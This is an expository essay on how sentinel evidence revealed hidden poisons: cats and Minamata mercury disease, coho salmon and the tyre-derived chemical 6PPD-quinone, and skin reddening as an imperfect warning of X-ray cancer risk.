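A survey of this kind leaves some doubt, because fishing families also differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as how close they live to the water. A feeding experiment avoids this problem by changing only an animal's diet. Takamine's *A Social History of Minamata Disease* (2022) reports that in 1957 Hasuo Ito, the director of the public health centre, fed cats on fish and shellfish from the bay, and they developed similar signs. Ito could therefore show that eating the seafood was enough to cause the signs without having to know what was in it.

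In Ui's less tidy account of the early experiments, laboratory animals fed on bay fish did become ill, but their symptoms seemed completely different from the patients'. He does not name the species, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, the fish poisoned the animals that ate them. How closely the illness resembled the human disease mattered a great deal for identifying the poison, but much less for deciding whether to eat the fish.

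### The refusal of a fishing ban

The prefecture warned people against eating seafood from the bay on 4 November 1956. In March 1957 it considered using the Food Sanitation Act, which allowed local governments to ban the sale of a dangerous food. It had the power to do this alone, but asked the Ministry of Health and Welfare for an opinion. In September the ministry replied that the warnings should continue, but that the prefecture could not apply the Act because there was "no clear evidence that all fish and all shellfish are poisoned".

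Hardly any closure of a fishing ground could meet this standard. Officials would have to test every fish, and the testing would leave none to sell. American states that test shellfish on mice close a whole area based on samples. Japan had not required such proof before either. In 1950, Shizuoka Prefecture used the same Act against poisonous shellfish without knowing what the poison was.

In 1990 the government gave the further reason that nobody had identified the poison in 1957. Tsuda, Yorifuji and Harada (2011), in *Environmental Health Research Implications of Methylmercury*, argue that this was no reason to wait, since people can avoid a food without knowing what is wrong with it. They seem clearly right. Knowing the poison would have helped doctors and chemists, but to impose a ban the government only needed to know which food was dangerous and where it came from, and investigators knew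 both.

A more serious reason to hesitate was that a ban on sales would have taken income from the families most at risk without stopping them from eating the fish. They were poor, lived by fishing and ate their own catch. But this is an argument for compensating them, and officials may have wanted to avoid that. Nobuo Miyazawa, a historian of the disease, thinks the prefecture was worried about the claims Chisso would face. Meanwhile, the trade ministry was pressing other officials every week never to restrict the factory's waste water, arguing that Japan's economic growth depended on companies like Chisso.

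Warnings alone did not protect people. In 1960 the prefecture measured mercury in the hair of 1,645 healthy fishermen from around the Shiranui Sea, which the bay opens into, but nobody told them their results. The median was 30 parts per million in Minamata, compared with 2.1 among unexposed residents of Kumamoto city.

A ban in 1957 could therefore have prevented a great deal of harm, especially as the factory made about five times as much acetaldehyde in 1960 as in 1955. It is harder to say what action the animal deaths alone could have justified before May 1956. Dead cats, birds and fish all pointed towards the bay, but cats also die of infections, and closing a fishery on a guess would have ruined people who might have been in no danger. A feeding experiment would not have carried that risk. In 1954, when the newspaper was reporting on the mice, someone could have run the experiment that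 Ito ran later. A similar result would have given people good reason to stop eating the fish nearly two years before Noda saw the first girl.

The authorities might not have listened, since in 1957 the ministry had evidence from dead patients, household surveys and sick cats, and still would not support a ban.

### Finding the poison

The mud of the bay contained so many toxic substances that the university researchers could not tell which one was causing the disease, and Chisso would not say what it used. The researchers tested suspected poisons on cats, but manganese, selenium and thallium did not reproduce the disease. They had considered mercury first but ruled it out because they assumed nobody would dump such an expensive material into the sea.

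The decisive clue came from human patients. In March 1958 a visiting British neurologist, Douglas McAlpine, examined 15 of them and noticed that their narrowed vision, poor hearing and unsteady movements closely resembled methylmercury poisoning, which British doctors had described in 1940. Tadao Takeuchi, a researcher at Kumamoto University, saw the same resemblance. He found mercury in the organs of people who had died and produced similar symptoms in cats by feeding them organic mercury (mercury bound to carbon). In July 1959 the university announced that mercury was the cause.

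Makio Uchida, also at Kumamoto, and his colleagues extracted a methylmercury compound from the shellfish and used it to cause the disease in cats and mice. Later researchers similarly separated a mixture to find what was killing coho salmon.

The university researchers still did not know where the organic mercury came from. They suspected the factory's vinyl chloride plant because Chisso had not told them about the acetaldehyde plant. Vinyl chloride production used inorganic mercury, and they could not explain how it became organic.

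### Cat 400

Hosokawa was better placed than anyone at the university to test the theory, because he could get waste samples from inside the factory. Eto, Yasutake and colleagues (2001), in *Reappraisal of the Historic 1959 Cat Experiment in Minamata*, explain that the university's announcement prompted the company's doctors to test it. The doctors mixed waste from the acetaldehyde plant into the food of ten cats.

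One of these animals, cat 400, received the waste water every day for 78 days, though the European Environment Agency's history does not give the daily dose. On 7 October 1959 Hosokawa confirmed that the cat had Minamata disease. The seven-day test that drug makers were then using on mice and guinea pigs would have ended long before such a slow poison caused symptoms.

Ito had traced the disease to the fish by experiment. Hosokawa's experiment, which used no chemical analysis, traced it further to one production line in one factory, a process the university was overlooking.

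Chisso kept the result secret and stopped the experiments. According to Ui, the company also used selected extracts from Hosokawa's report as evidence that its waste was harmless. One sick cat is weak evidence, but the natural response would have been to feed the waste to more cats. When the company let Hosokawa resume in 1960, cats given the same waste again fell ill, and the company kept those results secret too. Hosokawa resigned in 1962. That year Ui and a photographer, Shisei Kuwabara, found notes of the experiments at the factory, and Kuwabara photographed the notes while the doctor they were visiting was out of the room.

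Evidence that the experiment took place comes from more than the company's opponents. Hosokawa confirmed it in 1970, testifying from his hospital bed a few months before he died. Eto and colleagues also examined preserved tissue from another of the ten cats, number 717, and found brain damage typical of methylmercury poisoning.

Scientists have since disagreed about which mercury compound poisoned cat 717. *Rethinking the Minamata Tragedy* (2020) used X-rays to study mercury in the cat's brain and proposed that the factory had mainly released alpha-mercuri-acetaldehyde, not methylmercury. Smithsonian Magazine reported that others in the field criticized the paper and suggested its results were overstated. *Health Effects of Methylmercury in Coastal Areas of the Yatsushiro Sea* objects that the proposal rests on one cat, while other researchers have found methylmercury in the factory, the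 seafood and the patients. This is a strong objection. The dispute does little to weaken Hosokawa's conclusion, because the waste made the cats ill whichever compound was responsible.

### Rival theories and the admission of 1968

Chisso and its allies offered other explanations. The director of a chemical industry association suggested that the military had dumped explosives in the bay. Raisaku Kiyoura, a professor in Tokyo, blamed amines, which are compounds related to ammonia. Another professor blamed rotten fish, an especially odd theory because even the poor there could eat as much fresh fish as they liked.

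The company's better arguments were that nobody had explained how inorganic mercury could become organic, and that people living near similar factories did not have the disease. But one of its own researchers had shown in 1951 that acetaldehyde production creates organic mercury. Ishihara writes in *History of Ignorance of Methylmercury Toxicity and Intoxication in Japan* that published reports of this reaction, and of methylmercury poisoning, were available in Japan before the plant opened. In 1962 Katsuro Irukayama, a Kumamoto professor, extracted methylmercury chloride from the plant's sludge. *Studies on the Origin of the Causative Agent of Minamata Disease* (Irukayama, Tajima and Fujiki, 1967) reports that mixing acetaldehyde with inorganic mercury in the laboratory produced methylmercury compounds.

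The argument about other factories failed twice. In September 1958 Chisso had moved the acetaldehyde plant's outfall from the bay to the Minamata River. Hosokawa objected, warning that new patients near the river would prove the waste was the cause. Fish and cats began to die further along the coast, and from 1959 villagers there fell ill too. In 1965 doctors found the disease hundreds of kilometres away in Niigata, where cats had also gone mad and died, downstream of an acetaldehyde plant belonging to another company, Showa Denko.

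On 26 September 1968 the government accepted that waste from the two companies had caused the disease. Chisso had stopped making acetaldehyde that May because it no longer needed to. By then the factory had put 488 tonnes of mercury into the sea.

### Children who had never eaten fish

In 1961 Harada met two brothers in Minamata with identical symptoms. Their mother told him that the elder had Minamata disease, but that the younger, who was five, had cerebral palsy, because he had been born that way and had never eaten fish. She did not believe this. She had eaten the same fish as her husband, who died in 1954, and thought she had few symptoms because her younger son had absorbed the mercury in the womb. Harada dismissed this as an unfounded idea from a layperson. Doctors then believed that the placenta kept poisons out, which thalidomide would also soon disprove.

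The number of cases supported the mother's account. Of 188 children born between 1955 and 1958 in the three worst-affected areas, 13 had severe symptoms resembling cerebral palsy. At the usual Japanese rate of 0.2 to 0.6%, there would have been about one at most. Their mothers had eaten a lot of fish but had only mild symptoms.

The university's first survey had stated that there were no infant cases. City officials and the council that certified patients told researchers who disagreed that they had no proof. Mothers who asked for help with medical costs were told to wait until some of the children had died and been autopsied. Two autopsies eventually confirmed methylmercury poisoning before birth, and in December 1962 doctors officially diagnosed 17 children. In 1968 Harada realised that he could still measure the children's exposure, because Japanese families traditionally keep a baby's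 umbilical cord. Methylmercury levels in the cords rose and fell with the factory's production.

The cat experiments could not have detected harm before birth, because Ito and Hosokawa fed contaminated food to adult cats and observed only those cats. To detect it, they would have had to give pregnant cats too little of the contaminated food to make them visibly ill and then examine the kittens. Nobody had a reason to try that while doctors believed the placenta protected the fetus.

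### Milder poisoning

Convulsing cats were also a poor guide to the effects of smaller doses. They showed that the fish could kill, but a cat cannot report numbness or a narrowing field of vision, and one that seems healthy may have both. If no cats had convulsed, that would not have shown that people could safely eat the fish for thirty years.

Researchers made a similar mistake with people. In the early 1960s the university examined 1,152 residents and found 131 with neurological signs like those of the disease, 24 of them severe. The certifying council recognised two. The team had no unexposed group for comparison and did not follow up the 131, yet it wrote in 1962 that the disease seemed to have ended. The researchers were under attack for their mercury theory and had concentrated on typical, severe cases that nobody could dispute. As a result, nobody learned how common milder poisoning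 was or how much mercury caused it.

That gap became a legal problem once patients could claim compensation. In 1971 the government told examiners to presume that a fish-eater with the characteristic signs had the disease, even if other causes were possible. Claims rose sharply, and in 1977 the government adopted much stricter criteria. The Supreme Court ruled against these criteria in 2004, but the government kept them. Critics say they exclude people with real but less obvious damage. *Health Effects of Methylmercury in Coastal Areas of the Yatsushiro Sea* supports this view, reporting similar but milder illness in communities far from Minamata.

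According to Yorifuji, Kumamoto and Kagoshima prefectures had officially recognised 2,282 patients by January 2019, and several tens of thousands of residents reportedly have neurological signs related to methylmercury. The first figure counts only people who applied and met the criteria, so it does not measure how many people the fish harmed.

The courts are still deciding who counts as a victim. In September 2023 the Osaka District Court ruled against the state in a case about people left out of earlier relief schemes. The state appealed, and the Environment Ministry called the ruling "not science", Toyo Keizai Online reported that October. In July 2026 members of several opposition parties submitted a bill to the upper house of parliament that would make the state responsible for relief to all victims, according to Shimbun Akahata, the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, which co-sponsored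 the bill.

On 1 October 2026 the Osaka court ordered Kumamoto Prefecture to recognise a 74-year-old man as a patient but rejected his claim for damages from the state, the Saitama Shimbun reported. He would have been a small child when the cats began to die. A separate suit by people from Niigata, against the state and the former Showa Denko, had an appeal hearing in Tokyo on 20 October.

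## Coho salmon and a poison from car tyres

Coho salmon died in streams around Seattle from a substance that was missing from the databases of pollutants and tyre chemicals. Nobody could have recognised it from the symptoms, as a visiting neurologist did at Minamata with a poison that doctors had already described. Finding the substance took about two decades. Chemists identified it by dividing a lethal mixture into parts, testing each part on live fish, and dividing the lethal part again.

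### Dead fish in restored streams

In the 1990s Seattle and neighbouring cities restored several urban streams for salmon. They removed culverts that blocked the fish, laid gravel for nests and replanted the banks. From 1999 surveyors walked the streams each autumn to see whether the fish were coming back. Coho did return from the sea to spawn. But many swam in circles at the surface with their mouths gaping, lost their balance and died within hours, the females still full of eggs.

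*Recurrent Die-Offs of Adult Coho Salmon Returning to Spawn in Puget Sound* (Scholz, Myers and colleagues, 2011) reports daily surveys of Longfellow Creek in Seattle from 2002 to 2009. The researchers counted only females, and classed a death as premature if the female still had more than half her eggs. Between 67% and 100% of the females died prematurely each year. In Fortson Creek, a forested stream north of the city, only one in 114 did.

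These coho were accidental sentinels, like the Minamata cats. Few coho lived in the city's streams, and many of those in Longfellow Creek had strayed from a hatchery pen in the bay. Without the restoration projects, fewer would have got upstream, and probably nobody would have been counting them.

### The usual suspects

Scholz and colleagues first checked common causes of salmon deaths. The water was cool and rich in oxygen, and ammonia during storms was less than a tenth of the level considered harmful over long periods. The dying fish were in good physical condition. Those in Longfellow Creek had more kinds of infection per fish than healthy coho elsewhere, but no single infection was consistently associated with the deaths. Common insecticides block a brain enzyme, so fish poisoned by them should have had low enzyme activity. The enzyme's activity in the dying coho was slightly higher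 than in some healthy groups.

That left metals and petroleum hydrocarbons, which both come from motor vehicles. The dying coho had more cadmium, lead and nickel in their gills than healthy hatchery fish, and more traces of petroleum in their bile. But the team had sampled dying fish from the city and healthy fish from elsewhere, because it did not want to kill healthy urban fish that might still spawn. Any pollutant common in cities would therefore have been higher in the dying fish, whether or not it harmed them. Scholz and colleagues warned that evidence of exposure did not establish the cause.

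*Landscape Ecotoxicology of Coho Salmon Spawner Mortality in Urban Streams* compared streams and found that the deaths were most strongly associated with paved and other impervious surfaces, local roads and commercial property. Rain seemed to matter too, although the relationship between total rainfall and deaths over the eight years of surveys was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.19). In 2002, after an unusually dry autumn, two weeks of storms brought coho into Longfellow Creek, and all of them died.

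The most likely cause was something that rain washed off the roads. But the pollutants researchers knew about were usually present in runoff at concentrations well below those that kill trout and salmon in laboratory tests.

### Testing the runoff itself

*Coho salmon spawner mortality in western US urban watersheds* reports that healthy adult coho died when researchers put them in runoff collected from a busy road. Other coho did not develop the syndrome in clean water with added metals and petroleum hydrocarbons, at concentrations at least as high as those in real runoff. A third group survived in road runoff that had first passed through columns of soil.

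The second result showed that the two leading suspects were not enough to explain the deaths. The third gave cities a way to protect the fish before anyone knew what was killing them. As with the feeding experiments at Minamata, identifying the source was enough to justify action.

Researchers then turned to tyres. Chemists had found that water in which they soaked particles of tyre tread resembled both road runoff and the water of streams where coho died, according to ITRC's case study *Effect Directed Nontarget Analysis Identifies 6PPD-Q as Cause of Urban Runoff Mortality*. In *Treading Water*, McIntyre, Prat and colleagues (2021) showed that this liquid, or leachate, reproduced the syndrome in adult coho but did not affect chum salmon, a closely related species.

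### Dividing the mixture

The researchers now had a lethal liquid that they could make whenever they needed it, but it contained thousands of chemicals. Tian and colleagues described how they found the poison in a paper that the journal Science published online in December 2020. Kolodziej (2021), the paper's senior author, later summarised the search in a set of slides. The method works as follows:

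1. Soak tyre particles in water and confirm that the leachate kills coho.
2. Separate it into fractions according to some chemical property, such as electric charge or polarity.
3. Put five juvenile coho into 15 to 30 litres of water containing one of the fractions, and wait 24 hours. Do the same for each of the others.
4. Set aside the fractions in which the fish survive, and divide the lethal one again by a different property.
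5. Repeat until only a few chemicals remain.

The team counted chemicals with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts molecules by mass. The count fell from 2,216 in the original leachate to 1,355, then 659, 225, 26 and 4. These numbers are approximate because the instrument misses some chemicals and can count others more than once.

Five coho were enough for a reliable test, unlike the five mice used to test vaccines, because the leachate killed nearly every fish. In 27 trials of the whole leachate, 98.5% of 135 coho died, while none of 125 died in clean water or water with only the solvent added. By the rule of three, the background death rate was probably below 2.4%. At that rate, the chance of five fish dying independently in a harmless tank is less than one in 100 million. A fault in the tank could still kill all five together, so the test is worth repeating.

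Using juveniles was risky, because Scholz and colleagues had kept 24 of them in water diverted from Longfellow Creek during the 2003 run and all had survived. A juvenile's risk of dying in that water was therefore probably below about 12%, so luck does not explain why the juveniles survived while adults died. Adults may be more sensitive, or the diverted water may have contained less of the poison. However, the leachate killed juveniles reliably, and they were much easier to keep in a laboratory than adults.

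The method has two limits. If two chemicals had killed the fish only in combination, separating them would have made every fraction look safe, and the team would have had to recombine fractions. The method also needs a test that gives results quickly. If each round took as long as the test on cat 400 at Minamata, five rounds would take more than a year, and the method would be useless for a poison that takes decades to cause harm.

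### From a formula to a tyre preservative

One of the last four chemicals, with the formula C₁₈H₂₂N₂O₂, stood out. The team could not find it in the scientific literature or in databases of environmental and tyre chemicals. They guessed that it had formed from another chemical, so they looked for a known tyre ingredient with the same numbers of carbon and nitrogen atoms. They found 6PPD (C₁₈H₂₄N₂), which has two more hydrogen atoms than the unknown chemical and no oxygen.

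Manufacturers have added 6PPD to tyres since the 1960s, and it makes up 0.4 to 2% of a typical tyre formulation, according to *A Review of N-(1,3-Dimethylbutyl)-N′-phenyl-p-Phenylenediamine (6PPD) and Its Derivative 6PPD-Quinone in the Environment*. Ozone in the air makes rubber crack. 6PPD moves to the surface of the tyre and reacts with the ozone first, which protects the rubber but also produces 6PPD-quinone. Tyres shed particles onto the road as they wear, and rain washes the quinone into streams.

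To confirm the identification, the team reacted 6PPD with ozone in the laboratory, purified the product and exposed coho to it. The pure substance caused the same symptoms and killed them. This test was essential because the final lethal fraction had contained other chemicals, any of which might have been responsible.

The team first estimated that 0.79 micrograms per litre would kill half the fish in a test, but later lowered the figure to 0.095. That is about a quarter of a gram in an Olympic swimming pool. *Acute Toxicity Testing of the Tire Rubber–Derived Chemical 6PPD‐quinone on Atlantic Salmon* attributes the change to better analytical methods and to commercial reference standards, which are samples of known purity used to calibrate instruments. A later report for the Washington State Department of Ecology gives a range of 0.041 to 0.095 micrograms per litre.

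The correction did not affect the identification, because the same fish had died in the same water. But it matters a great deal to anyone setting a safe limit. *Uptake and Biotransformation of the Tire Rubber-derived Contaminants 6-PPD and 6-PPD Quinone* reports measured concentrations of up to 0.42 micrograms per litre in streams on the US West Coast. That is more than four times the corrected lethal concentration, but about half the original one. A regulator who compared it with the uncorrected figure could have concluded that most coho would survive.

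### The choice of fish

In 2006 coho and chum were spawning together in Piper's Creek in Seattle. All nine of the female coho that Scholz and colleagues examined had died with their eggs still inside them, compared with five of 135 female chum. Surveyors saw coho dying next to chum that were digging and defending nests. If chum had been the only salmon to return to the restored streams, there would have been no alarm, and chemists testing their fractions on chum would have had no lethal fraction to follow.

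The usual laboratory fish would have been little better. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* reports that zebrafish and fathead minnows, which regulators commonly use in toxicity tests, are at least a hundred times less sensitive to 6PPD-quinone than coho. The review compares this case to diclofenac, a cattle painkiller that poisoned vultures feeding on the carcasses. In both cases, tests on the species that people happened to choose did not reveal the danger to the one that died. The same problem arises when companies test drugs on animals.

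How closely a fish is related to coho also does not reliably predict whether it is at risk. Road runoff has killed juvenile rainbow trout and chinook salmon but not sockeye, although all three belong to the same genus as coho and chum.

UW Tacoma's *Solvent extraction and aqueous leaching of tire tread particles* describes coho as a widely accepted sentinel for habitat quality in the western United States. Coho are an excellent sentinel for 6PPD-quinone because they are extremely sensitive to it, but that is no evidence that they are unusually sensitive to other chemicals. A stream where coho are healthy may therefore still contain something that kills other animals, such as frogs.

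People surveyed adult coho in autumn, which also limited what they found. In January 2026, *Roadway Runoff Induced Acute Mortality in Juvenile Coho Salmon* reported that runoff from spring storms kills young coho too, and the deaths of such small fish are easy to miss when nobody is looking for them.

### Mechanism, other species and people

Researchers know what kills the coho, but they do not fully understand how. The Washington Department of Ecology's *6PPD Update* (2026) reports that US Geological Survey scientists found dying cells in the tissues that coho use for smell and taste. This damage could make it harder for a fish to feed or find its way, but it does not obviously explain death within hours. *6PPD and 6PPD-Q Induce Mitochondrial Dysfunction in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* found that in yeast both chemicals disrupt mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. This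 is a useful lead, but a yeast study cannot explain why coho die and chum do not.

Basic tests on many other animals are still under way. Researchers finished exposing Pacific chorus frogs in May 2026, and that August they were analysing the results and starting on bullfrogs. The Geological Survey has begun studying the larvae of Pacific lamprey, a fish important to Native American tribes, partly because little is known about how tyre chemicals affect it.

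Researchers have found both 6PPD and 6PPD-quinone in people, according to the Washington Department of Ecology. This shows exposure but does not by itself show harm. 6PPD can cause skin allergies. *Safer Products for Washington Cycle 2*, an article by the American campaign group Toxic-Free Future, says that 6PPD-quinone can pose a hazard to human reproduction, but gives no dose and cites no human cases. Coho deaths do not predict what happens to chum salmon, so they are poor evidence about harm to people.

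### Finding a replacement

Regulators have so far mostly gathered information. California listed tyres containing 6PPD as a priority product in October 2023, which required manufacturers to start looking for alternatives. USTMA's *6PPD Stage 1 Alternatives Analysis Report* covers the first stage of that search. In November 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency signed an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early step that imposes no restrictions.

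Washington State has gone further. Its legislature's 2024 law, *Motor vehicle tire containing 6PPD*, requires the Department of Ecology to decide what to do about these tyres and to consider the safety of drivers and passengers. The department has until June 2027 to decide on this and other products. It published a draft on 3 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December (Bergeson, 2026, *Comments on Washington's Draft Regulatory Determinations for 15 Product Categories Are Due*). The department can restrict a chemical, require manufacturers to report it, or take no action, but it can restrict a chemical only when safer alternatives are available. Toxic-Free Future says the department has not identified a safer alternative to 6PPD because the candidates are still in development. In *From cookware to cosmetics, Washington state proposes new protections against toxic chemicals*, the group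 called for stronger action on tyres than the draft proposed.

The group wants the legislature to set a deadline instead. In 2026 legislators considered a bill that would have banned 6PPD and "regrettable" substitutes from 2035. A deadline would give manufacturers a reason to hurry, but it would not guarantee a safe replacement in time. The provision on substitutes is at least as important as the date. Chemicals closely related to 6PPD also protect rubber, and the quinones of two of them, IPPD and 7PPD, kill coho at relatively low concentrations. If the state banned only 6PPD, manufacturers could switch to one of these and coho would keep dying.

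Any replacement that protects rubber by reacting with ozone will also turn into other chemicals, so researchers have to age it in ozone and test the products as well as the original chemical. The replacement also has to protect tyres from cracking. In one laboratory test for the Department of Ecology, strips of rubber containing two proprietary chemicals, Kuminox 19 and SA6000, resisted cracking about as well as rubber with 6PPD. The test did not measure the chemicals' toxicity. In August 2026 Flexsys (2026), a maker of tyre additives, announced that it had narrowed its search to two molecules and that the Geological Survey would test their toxicity independently.

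A 24-hour test on coho is now an obvious requirement for any candidate to replace 6PPD. It can rule out another chemical that kills coho as quickly as 6PPD-quinone does, but not one that slowly damages their fertility or kills a species nobody has tested. Manufacturers used 6PPD for decades before anyone identified its quinone, and they make about 3 billion tyres a year, so a harmful replacement would spread widely before anyone noticed its slower effects. Soil filters kept coho alive before anyone knew about 6PPD-quinone, and they may also remove some of whatever replaces 6PPD, but only from the runoff that passes through them.

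## Reddened skin as a warning of X-ray injury

A large dose of X-rays reddens the skin within weeks, and much smaller doses can cause cancer decades later. For about half a century, doctors and physicists treated reddened skin as the sign of too much exposure and assumed that people without visible injury were safe. This worked well for preventing burns, but reddened skin was a poor guide to the risk of cancer.

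### The first burns

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and many people began experimenting with them at once. *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) lists the injuries that followed. Within three months, one experimenter had given himself a bald patch by trying to detect a coin through his head. A month later Thomas Edison complained of sore, red eyes, and two months after that came a report of painful reddening of the skin, or erythema. Before the end of the year, many workers had burned their hands.

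One man exposed his abdomen to X-rays for two hours a day and developed pain and diarrhoea. The symptoms cleared during a fortnight in the country, returned when he resumed his experiments, and disappeared once he shielded himself with lead.

Something near the tube was clearly causing the injuries, but people disagreed about what. Sylvanus Thompson, the first president of Britain's Röntgen Society, thought it might be electric charges. Others suspected ultraviolet light, platinum particles from the tube or chemicals in the fluorescent screen.

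The inventor Nikola Tesla blamed the burns on ozone, which he thought the rays produced on contact with the skin. *Why X-rays Burn the Skin* (1897) reports his advice to keep air away from the hands by immersing them in oil. Tesla had noticed that the harm fell sharply with distance. Hrabak, Stern Padovan and colleagues point out that he attributed this to lower concentrations of ozone instead of the inverse square law. Under that law, doubling the distance from the tube spreads the rays over four times the area, so the skin receives a quarter as much.

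His theory led to both good and bad advice. He told surgeons and others who worked close to the tube to limit exposures to two or three minutes, which helped whatever the cause. He also recommended a layer of oil, which keeps out ozone but lets most X-rays through.

Experiments gradually ruled out some of the explanations. *Injurious Effects of the Roentgen Rays* (1898) describes a blue glass tube with a clear window that injured only the skin opposite the window. This counted against ultraviolet light as the cause, because the blue glass would have let it through. In another experiment, lead and tin foil protected the skin beneath them, but this was less informative because foil also blocks ozone and electric charge.

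Elihu Thomson, an American engineer, deliberately exposed a finger to an X-ray tube for half an hour a day over several days. The finger swelled, stiffened, reddened and blistered. According to a history of radiation protection from Idaho State University, this convinced Thomson that X-rays were harmful, but many prominent physicians still denied it or blamed the injuries on misuse. *Mr. Tesla on X-Ray Burns* (1897) accepted that the rays acted on the skin, but suggested that the serious cases were due more to neglect or bad treatment of the burn. Doll dates general agreement to Kienböck's experiments on rats in 1900, whose results Rollins confirmed in Boston the following year.

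### Skin as a measuring instrument

X-ray workers had no agreed unit of exposure until 1928, so many tested the rays on their own bodies several times a day. They judged the strength of a tube by how much it reddened a hand held in the beam. They also put a hand between the tube and a fluorescent screen to check how well the rays penetrated. The European Environment Agency notes that the second practice was still routine in 1903, when the German radiologist Albers-Schönberg warned that it was dangerous.

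This practice led to the erythema dose, the amount of radiation that just reddens the skin. For a typical beam, it was about 6 gray (Gy), a unit of absorbed radiation energy. *Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015) gives a modern threshold of about 2 Gy for the first reddening after a single exposure, and about 24 Gy for ulcers.

The unit was rough because the result depended on the patient's age and complexion, the type of rays and the observer's colour vision. One definition called for a faint reddening or bronzing in 80% of patients, and another for a pronounced reddening of the skin of a young blonde. Reddening could also take ten to twenty days to appear, which was too late to stop an overlong exposure, so it could only help people avoid repeating the mistake.

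A limit proposed in 1902 used a photographic plate instead. Each day, a worker was to receive no more radiation than would visibly fog the plate, about 0.1 Gy. This was simply the smallest amount that people could easily detect, and a worker who received it every day would have accumulated a full erythema dose in two months.

### Cancer in damaged skin

About four years after Röntgen's discovery, skin cancers began to appear on the hands of X-ray workers, in skin that was already chronically inflamed. In 1936 the German Röntgen Society put up a monument to 169 people who had died from radiation work, and a supplementary list added 191 more in 1959.

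Kemerink and colleagues used a memorial book and other records to study 412 such victims. Skin cancer had killed 71% of those whose cause of death was known. For people who died of skin cancer caused by X-rays, they worked out how long each stage of the disease took to appear, as a German doctor named Hesse had done in 1911.

| Average time from first using X-rays | Hesse, 1911 | Kemerink and colleagues, 2015 |
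|---|---|---|
| Chronic dermatitis | 7.5 years | 8.5 years |
| Skin cancer (or, in 2015, first lost finger) | 9 years | 19.5 years |
| Death | 9.5 years | 30.4 years |

Hesse could look back on only 15 years of X-ray work, so he could not have seen any cancer that took longer than that to appear. The two averages for dermatitis are similar because most of the dermatitis, unlike most of the cancers, had already appeared by 1911.

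In these patients, visible damage appeared about a decade before cancer, so it was reasonable to hope that preventing the damage would prevent the cancer. But the way doctors identified radiation cancers made the connection between the two look stronger than it was. According to Doll, they attributed cancers of the larynx, thyroid and other organs to earlier radiotherapy because the tumours grew in scarred tissue where such cancers were otherwise uncommon. They would not have counted a cancer that radiation had caused without leaving a scar, because it would have looked like any other cancer.

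Precautions made X-ray work much safer. Kemerink and colleagues estimate that someone who started in 1896 had a 10 to 25% risk of eventually dying from radiation. The risk fell to 1 or 2% for those who started between 1900 and 1908, and to almost nothing by 1935. These estimates include only deaths that somebody attributed to radiation.

### Mutscheller's tolerance dose

In September 1924 Arthur Mutscheller proposed to the American Roentgen Ray Society a dose that he believed an X-ray worker could tolerate indefinitely. He published the proposal in 1925. He had looked at physicians and technicians in shielded rooms and estimated their exposure from the current and voltage of the tube, the filter, their distance from it and the hours they worked. They were receiving about a tenth of an erythema dose a month, and none showed any sign of injury. To be safe, he divided this by ten:

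tolerance dose = 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100 of an erythema dose per month.

If an erythema dose is 6 Gy, this comes to 0.06 Gy a month, or 0.72 Gy a year. At that rate, a worker would accumulate one erythema dose in eight years and four months. In Sweden, Rolf Sievert arrived at about the same limit in a similar way, and in 1934 an American committee adopted a limit about half as high.

Mutscheller assumed that workers who looked well would stay well. X-rays had been in use for less than 30 years, and many of the skin cancers that early workers would develop had yet to appear. He also assumed that the body repaired small injuries as they occurred, so that only the rate of exposure mattered, not the lifetime total. The extra factor of ten allowed for errors in his estimates and for unusually sensitive people, but it could make the limit completely safe only if some dose above zero was harmless.

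The limit protected the skin quite well. Kemerink and colleagues cite 69 Gy as the total chronic exposure that causes long-term skin damage in half of people. A worker would take about 96 years to reach that total at Mutscheller's limit, but less than ten at the exposure his healthy workers were receiving. Setting the limit at a tenth of their exposure may therefore have prevented much damage that they had not yet had time to develop.

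### Why avoiding redness did not prevent cancer

Skin reddens after radiation has injured or killed many of its cells. Below a certain dose, the surviving cells replace the dead ones and the skin looks unchanged. Above that dose, more radiation causes a worse burn.

Cancer can begin with a single cell that survives with damaged DNA and passes the damage on as it divides. A larger dose makes this more likely, but it does not make the resulting cancer more severe. If the risk is proportional to the dose, then

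added risk of cancer = *k* × *D*,

where *D* is the total dose and *k* is the risk per unit of dose. Spreading 6 Gy over eight years keeps the skin from reddening, but *D* is still 6 Gy. Slow exposure may make *k* smaller, and Doll notes that experts usually halve it for this reason, but half the risk of a large total dose is still considerable.

Much of this explanation was available by 1930. Hermann Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies roughly in proportion to the dose, and in 1930 McCombs and McCombs suggested that cancer starts with a mutation in a body cell. Experts accepted that any dose, however small, might damage the genes people pass to their children, so they shielded the ovaries and testes. They did not generally apply the same reasoning to cancer, and Doll writes that some distinguished radiobiologists still resisted doing so in 1960.

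### Leukaemia in radiologists

Leukaemia, a cancer of the blood-forming cells, leaves no burn to connect it with X-rays. Doctors reported four cases in radiation workers in 1911. Twenty years later Aubertin reported five radiologists with myeloid leukaemia, and over the same period he had seen only one other physician with the disease. So few cases were hard to interpret without knowing how many to expect, and Colwell and Russ, who reviewed X-ray injuries in 1934, still could not decide whether to include leukaemia.

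In a 1944 study, March matched the membership list of the American Roentgen Ray Society with death notices in the Journal of the American Medical Association and two radiological journals. Leukaemia accounted for 4.57% of the 173 radiologists' deaths with a known cause, compared with 0.44% of more than 50,000 deaths among other physicians. Eight of the radiologists died of leukaemia, while fewer than one such death would be expected from the other physicians' share.

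March compared shares of deaths, not death rates. If radiologists had been less likely to die of other diseases, or had died at different ages, leukaemia's share of their deaths could have been higher even if radiation had no effect. The specialist journals may also have recorded leukaemia more carefully. But March pointed out that some of the other physicians had used X-rays too, which would have made the difference look smaller. Schubauer-Berigan and Wenzl (2001) report that radiologists employed before 1940 had about three times the leukaemia death rate of other physicians after adjustment for age, so the excess was real, although the tenfold difference was probably too high.

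Leukaemia was relatively easy to detect because it is rare and tends to appear early, but other cancers needed much longer studies. American army X-ray technologists who trained during the Second World War showed no increase in cancer in a study that followed them until 1974. *Potential biomarkers of chronic low-dose radiation exposure for nuclear medicine technologists* points out that the study ended before most of the men reached the ages at which cancer is most common.

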